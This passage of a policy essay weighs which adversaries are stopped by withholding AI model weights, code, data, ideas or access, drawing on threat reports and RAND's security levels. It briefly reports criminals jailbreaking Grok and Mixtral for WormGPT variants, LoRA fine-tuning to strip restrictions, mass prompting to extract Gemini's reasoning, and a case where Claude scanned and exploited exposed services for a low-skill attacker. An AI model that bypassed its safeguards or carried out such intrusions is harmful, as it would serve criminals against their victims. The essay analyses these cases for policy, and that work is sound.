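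BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* says that restricting the data could gain meaningful time, but that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm it. Maiwald and colleagues provide some of that evidence. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, and training on the others didn't make up for it. Restricting data on a few families might therefore work without weakening models elsewhere. But the restriction would have to cover whole groups of related viruses, because Wei and colleagues found that data on one virus helps a model with its close relatives.

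In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) doubt that a short list would be enough. They argue that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also contribute to advanced abilities when a developer combines them. Evo 2's poor results on human viruses are evidence against this for now, since it was trained on trillions of letters of other DNA.

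### Objections from researchers

Restrictions would be hardest on people who study dangerous viruses in order to stop them. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, finds the proposal in *Science* compelling but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Black and colleagues, who favour stronger safeguards, acknowledge a similar drawback. A model that performs poorly on viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines, and speed matters most during an outbreak.

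Researchers also complain that biological data is already too hard to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes American data as highly siloed, with collections that don't work together, which harms both science and national security. Another set of permissions could make this worse. But Judd's remedy is managed access, and *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* presents secure, tiered sharing as a way to get large, carefully checked datasets to more researchers. Conditional access helps researchers when an owner currently shares nothing, but it makes data harder to get if it is already free to download.

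Some virologists question whether such precautions are needed. Many of those interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were sceptical about both the near-term benefits and risks of biology-specific AI, though they expected their views to change as the technology matured. The weak results from the retrained Evo 2 give some support to their scepticism.

The hardest practical problem is that much of the data is already public, as with the toxic-molecule program. Nobody can withdraw viral sequences that laboratories around the world have copied. New restrictions would therefore work best on measurements that nobody has yet made or published. In an outbreak, vaccine researchers need those data soonest, so any restrictions would have to allow their release within days.

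## Which adversaries each withheld layer stops

The value of withholding a layer depends on who wants it. Leaving viral data out of a biological model, for example, hinders people who only download the model, but not people who can spend $80 training it further. An adversary who lacks a layer can rebuild it, steal it, or wait for someone else to publish a substitute, and these take different abilities. A skilled thief may know nothing about training a model, and a university laboratory that could train one is unlikely to steal one.

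### People with no machine-learning skill

A person with no machine-learning skill can do almost nothing with a paper, training code or a list of settings. They need a finished product, so they depend on a developer's service or on someone else turning downloadable weights into an app.

Much of the evidence about such people comes from cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found that AI had not significantly reduced the skill a newcomer needs. Beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than code written by a model. Criminals who did adopt AI mostly chose mainstream products, and AI had its main effects in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots. They also saw encouraging evidence that the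 safeguards in those products were limiting new kinds of harm.

A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a more alarming case in which an attacker typed vague prompts that showed little skill, and Anthropic's Claude looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. One case doesn't overturn the forum evidence, which describes common practice. But coding agents are improving quickly, so the finding about beginners may not hold for long.

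Making fake images already takes no skill. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's report for the security company Trend Micro, describes apps that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude for little or no money. Withholding weights doesn't prevent this kind of harm if the developer's own service allows it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of the image generator in xAI's Grok, which people used in early 2026 to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI had promoted the product as having very few restrictions.

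### People who can run and fine-tune a model

Withholding the weights stops adversaries who can run and fine-tune a downloaded model but lack the money and staff to train a competitive one. Threat reports from 2025 and 2026 agree that criminals are in this group.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no genuinely homegrown criminal models at the end of 2025. They think this is because training a good model takes computing power, data and expertise, and it is much cheaper to get around the safeguards of a model that a company has already paid for. Hughes and colleagues likewise conclude that essentially nobody in the underground could develop a leading language model. They warn that security companies have an incentive to exaggerate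 criminal use of AI, but that incentive would bias these reports towards saying that criminals can build their own models.

Sellers often hide how little they have built. The seller of Xanthorox charged $300 a month for what it advertised as a private AI on its own servers. Google found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts. KawaiiGPT, a free program, passes its users' requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2.

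WormGPT is the best-known case that began with open weights. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025), a Portuguese hacker known as "Last" built it from GPT-J and shut it down in 2023 after the press exposed it. EleutherAI had published GPT-J's weights in 2021. A lone hacker probably couldn't have trained such a model, but could build on the published weights.

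Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, traced one version to Grok and another to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* dates the advertisement for the Mixtral version to October 2024 and reports that customers subscribed through Telegram. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that these were "not bespoke models built from the ground up".

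The seller in the Mixtral case could have rented the model from a hosting company instead of running it, which weakens the case as evidence about weights. The harm is also uncertain. The OECD's incident monitor classes the variants as an AI incident in *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), but the entry relies on press reports about the tools.

Fine-tuning is within reach of such people because they don't have to change all of a model's weights. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training produces a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

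*W + B × A*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With *B* only 8 columns wide and *A* only 8 rows high, the two together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, so people can do it on a home computer.

LoRA has many legitimate uses, but it is also behind the clearest example of harm from open weights. Hughes and colleagues cite an ARU study that found that communities sharing child sexual abuse material use LoRA to retrain models, partly to remove restrictions. These people could not have trained the original models, and they don't need accounts to use open weights, so the developer can't stop them by closing accounts.

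A company can cut off criminals who can use its model but don't have the weights. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe malicious programs that request code from a commercial model while they run. Once the company finds out, it revokes the program's access key, and every copy that relies on that key can no longer get code from the model. A program that runs its own model has no key to revoke. The security company ESET found one in August 2025, which turned out to be a university proof of concept. It had to download 11 gigabytes onto each infected computer, which a victim would probably notice.

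Criminals can replace accounts they lose. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers who offer shared accounts and resold keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers were using software that registers new accounts automatically and spreads requests across many of them. Withholding access from known offenders therefore makes misuse harder but seldom ends it.

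Lawfare's commentary argues that the attacker in its example could have used Qwen 3.6, a model people can run on their own machines, because ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models. Ciancaglini and Sancho found the downloadable uncensored models less powerful than a service built on Gemini. Both may be right. Withholding the best models' weights keeps criminals from attacks that only those models can carry out, but not for long, because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on hacking tests.

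### Volunteer groups and university laboratories

Volunteer groups and university laboratories have the skill to turn a description into code and collect public data. They mainly lack compute, as Cottier found for models like GPT-3. They are rarely adversaries themselves, but they publish what they build, so people who can only download a model no longer have to wait for one.

What students can rebuild depends on whether a sponsor pays for the training run, as Google did for those who copied GPT-2. Private data is a firmer barrier, since a sponsor can't donate another company's laboratory measurements.

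Some academics try to copy models through ordinary access, though few would steal a file. Google reported that researchers and companies around the world tried to extract Gemini's abilities in 2025. In one campaign, someone used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini print its full reasoning in the language of the question. Google says it noticed the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning.

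### Companies with large compute

A company with a lot of compute can rebuild nearly every layer. It may lack an idea until a competitor announces it, or good settings until it has run its own trials. But withholding code delayed Meta's copy of GPT-3 by only about two weeks. Such a company can also obtain layers without breaking in, by hiring people who know them or by distillation.

Legal terms restrain companies more than they restrain criminals. Drug companies could make little use of DeepMind's published code for AlphaFold 3 because the licence ruled out commercial work and they had reason to fear a lawsuit. An anonymous seller on Telegram can ignore such a licence. Publishing code under restrictive terms is therefore less risky for a developer worried mainly about commercial rivals than for one worried about crime.

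### State intelligence services

A state intelligence service can hire specialists and pay for compute, and unlike most companies, it can also steal. There is little public evidence that states have stolen leading models. Google saw no direct attacks on these models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. In May 2026 it described the models as "highly resilient to direct compromise", although attackers were targeting the software that connects them to other systems. But a successful theft might go unnoticed, and Google can't monitor every developer's systems.

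State groups use the same models as everyone else. Google caught groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using AI for research, programming and deceptive messages. In 2025, Ukrainian officials found malware that sent requests to a model hosted on Hugging Face. They linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group associated with the Russian military. Even a well-funded state group may prefer a public model if it is good enough.

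In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues examined what it would take to keep a determined state out. They sorted attackers into five classes by the size of operation they can mount.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
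| 2 | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten professionals for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists for several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

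Each class of attacker has a matching security level. A developer at level 3, for example, should be able to stop most attackers in class 3. At level 5, RAND claims only that the developer could plausibly stop most class 5 attacks.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended this scheme from weights to "insights", RAND's term for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These include much of what a developer withholds as ideas, descriptions and settings. The report lists 44 ways to obtain insights, 38 of which come from the earlier work on weights. The six additions include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, questioning an employee in casual conversation, and approaching a former employee.

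Twenty experts in AI and security judged which attackers could use each method. They rated human routes, such as social engineering (tricking people into giving something away) and former employees, highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including the amateur with $1,000. They thought exposed passwords and badly configured systems were also open to everyone. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

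RAND produced the ratings by combining experts' yes-or-no opinions into a five-point scale, so they don't count actual thefts. An amateur who could trick an employee somewhere might still fail to get a particular secret from a particular company. The ratings do show that a developer can't protect an idea with computer security alone.

### Why a small idea is hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that affect how easily an idea leaks and how much a thief would want it. The large clipping limit that DeepSeek used to train R1 illustrates them:

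- Size: the limit is a single number, which anyone can remember.
- Access: everyone who ran or debugged the training probably had to know it.
- Medium: a copy could be in the code, the training records, internal messages and the memories of staff.
- Observability: a user can't read the number off R1's answers, so here secrecy has an advantage.
- Transferability: the same kind of change helps other models, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team found with Qwen.
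- Shelf life: that team published another fix about eight weeks after R1's release.

Weights are easier to contain than ideas. At two bytes per number, the largest LLaMA model is a file of about 130 gigabytes, which nobody can memorise or pass on in conversation. Under RAND's second security level for weights, they are kept on servers and off laptops. A developer can't confine an idea this way if researchers have to discuss it to do their jobs.

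Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism behind modern language models was very valuable, yet a competitor might have learned it by overhearing a phone call. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only the parts they need.

The lower levels of protection require little more than normal company security. At level 4, staff would need permission for some foreign travel and could work remotely only from approved places. Level 5 would confine the most sensitive work to isolated buildings, possibly with living quarters. The experts who favoured such measures accepted that they were expensive, and disagreed with the others about whether protecting an idea was worth the disruption.

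### What a thief can do with weights and ideas

Someone who steals weights can use the model immediately if they have suitable hardware, but they gain only that model, which newer ones will overtake.

A thief who steals an idea must still train or adapt a model to benefit from it, but can then use it to improve one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A developer who had stolen this technique before its publication could have used it to make all its later models more useful.

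By one estimate, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year, that divides the requirement by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A thief who got a full year of progress that nobody else had would therefore need roughly a third of the usual compute. Most progress is shared between developers, so stealing a single company's secrets would probably save less.

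The value of the same theft can therefore vary widely between adversaries. A fraudster has no use for a better way to train a giant network, unless they can sell it to someone with the compute and staff to use it. A state with a large AI programme might value that method more than any finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make an exception for cheap techniques that improve an existing model through fine-tuning or better prompts, because a small team could apply those to open weights.

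### The actors and layers compared

The table gives each actor's most likely route to each withheld layer. "Wait" means the actor depends on someone else to publish a substitute. "No use" means the layer wouldn't help them even if they had it. The times come from single cases, such as GPT-3 and o1. An asterisk marks a judgement that no case tests directly.

| Withheld layer | No machine-learning skill | Can run and fine-tune | Volunteers or university | Company with large compute | State service |
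|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | No use* | Wait* | Wait* | Rebuild in about 6 months* | Steal* |
| Description | No use* | Wait* | Wait* | Rebuild in 4 months | Steal* |
| Code | No use* | Rebuild sometimes* | Rebuild in 2 months | Rebuild in 2 weeks | Rebuild* |
| Settings | No use* | Wait* | Rebuild in part | Rebuild in 2 months | Rebuild or steal* |
| Data from the public web | No use* | Wait* | Rebuild in 7 months | Rebuild in 7 weeks | Rebuild* |
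| Private data | No use* | Wait* | Wait* | Replace or license* | Steal* |
| Weights | Wait for an app | Wait 4 to 7 months | Wait or find a sponsor | Rebuild in 7 months | Steal* |
| Access | Resold account | Resold account | Apply for it* | False accounts (alleged) | Pooled accounts |

Withholding weights is most effective against people who can run a model but not train one. They can't rebuild the weights, and the threat reports contain no evidence that they steal them. But the protection ends when a richer group publishes an equally good model, so the developer doesn't control how long it lasts. Withholding code protects least against companies and states, and it makes little difference to people who couldn't use the code anyway.

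The column for states is based almost entirely on judgement. It assumes that theft takes less effort than independent work, which may be wrong for code and public data. It also assumes that the developer's security is below RAND's fourth or fifth level.

### Academics, safety testers and defenders

Withholding a layer also stops people who mean no harm. They won't buy a stolen account, so it stops them more reliably than it stops criminals. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes what academics lose when they can use a model only through its developer's service.

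The developer may change the model during a study. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat experiments on them.

A service also adds hidden instructions, filters and sometimes tools such as web search. If it gives a surprising answer, a researcher can't tell whether the language model or one of these additions produced it. A service that returns only text also hides the probabilities the model gave to other answers, which a study of medical diagnosis might need to measure the model's confidence. Asking the model how confident it is can't replace them, because the model can't directly read its own probabilities.

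Some research doesn't need weights. One recorded success proves that a model can do something, and a researcher can check a proposed solution to a problem wherever it came from. But Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are unsuitable for research on a model's internal workings. Such research may need the training data or code as well as the weights.

Outside safety testers face similar limits. Two groups partly reversed the effect of excluding viral data from Evo 2 by training the model further, which they could do only because the Arc Institute had published the weights. If a developer claimed the same protection for a closed model, outsiders would have to trust the developer or ask for special access. Special access can be enough for other tests. For example, AISI measured how well Claude Mythos Preview attacked a simulated network without a public copy of the weights, though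 the result may not apply to a later version.

The evidence is more mixed for defenders. Cohen's complaint that secrecy slowed work on detecting GPT-2's text was partly right. But Sophos notes that defenders usually have better access than criminals to commercial tools, and have engineering support and money to try new ones. Those advantages belong mainly to large organisations. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 of them, and a small software project outside that group had to wait.

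### Whether controlled access is enough

Supporters of withholding reply that a developer can serve legitimate users without publishing anything. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a developer could let researchers choose an exact version, promise to keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and offer the language model without the hidden instructions and filters. To their knowledge, no developer offered the version guarantees.

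These changes would allow reliable tests and comparisons, but not the study of a model's internal workings. For that, a developer could let approved researchers examine the weights on its own servers without releasing a copy. This would be safer than sending researchers the file, as Meta did with LLaMA a week before it leaked. But the developer could then turn down anyone likely to publish embarrassing results.

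When a developer restricts access to a model, the number of people it gives access matters as much as what it lets them do, because people without access may build their own model, as Rowan Zellers's group did with Grover.
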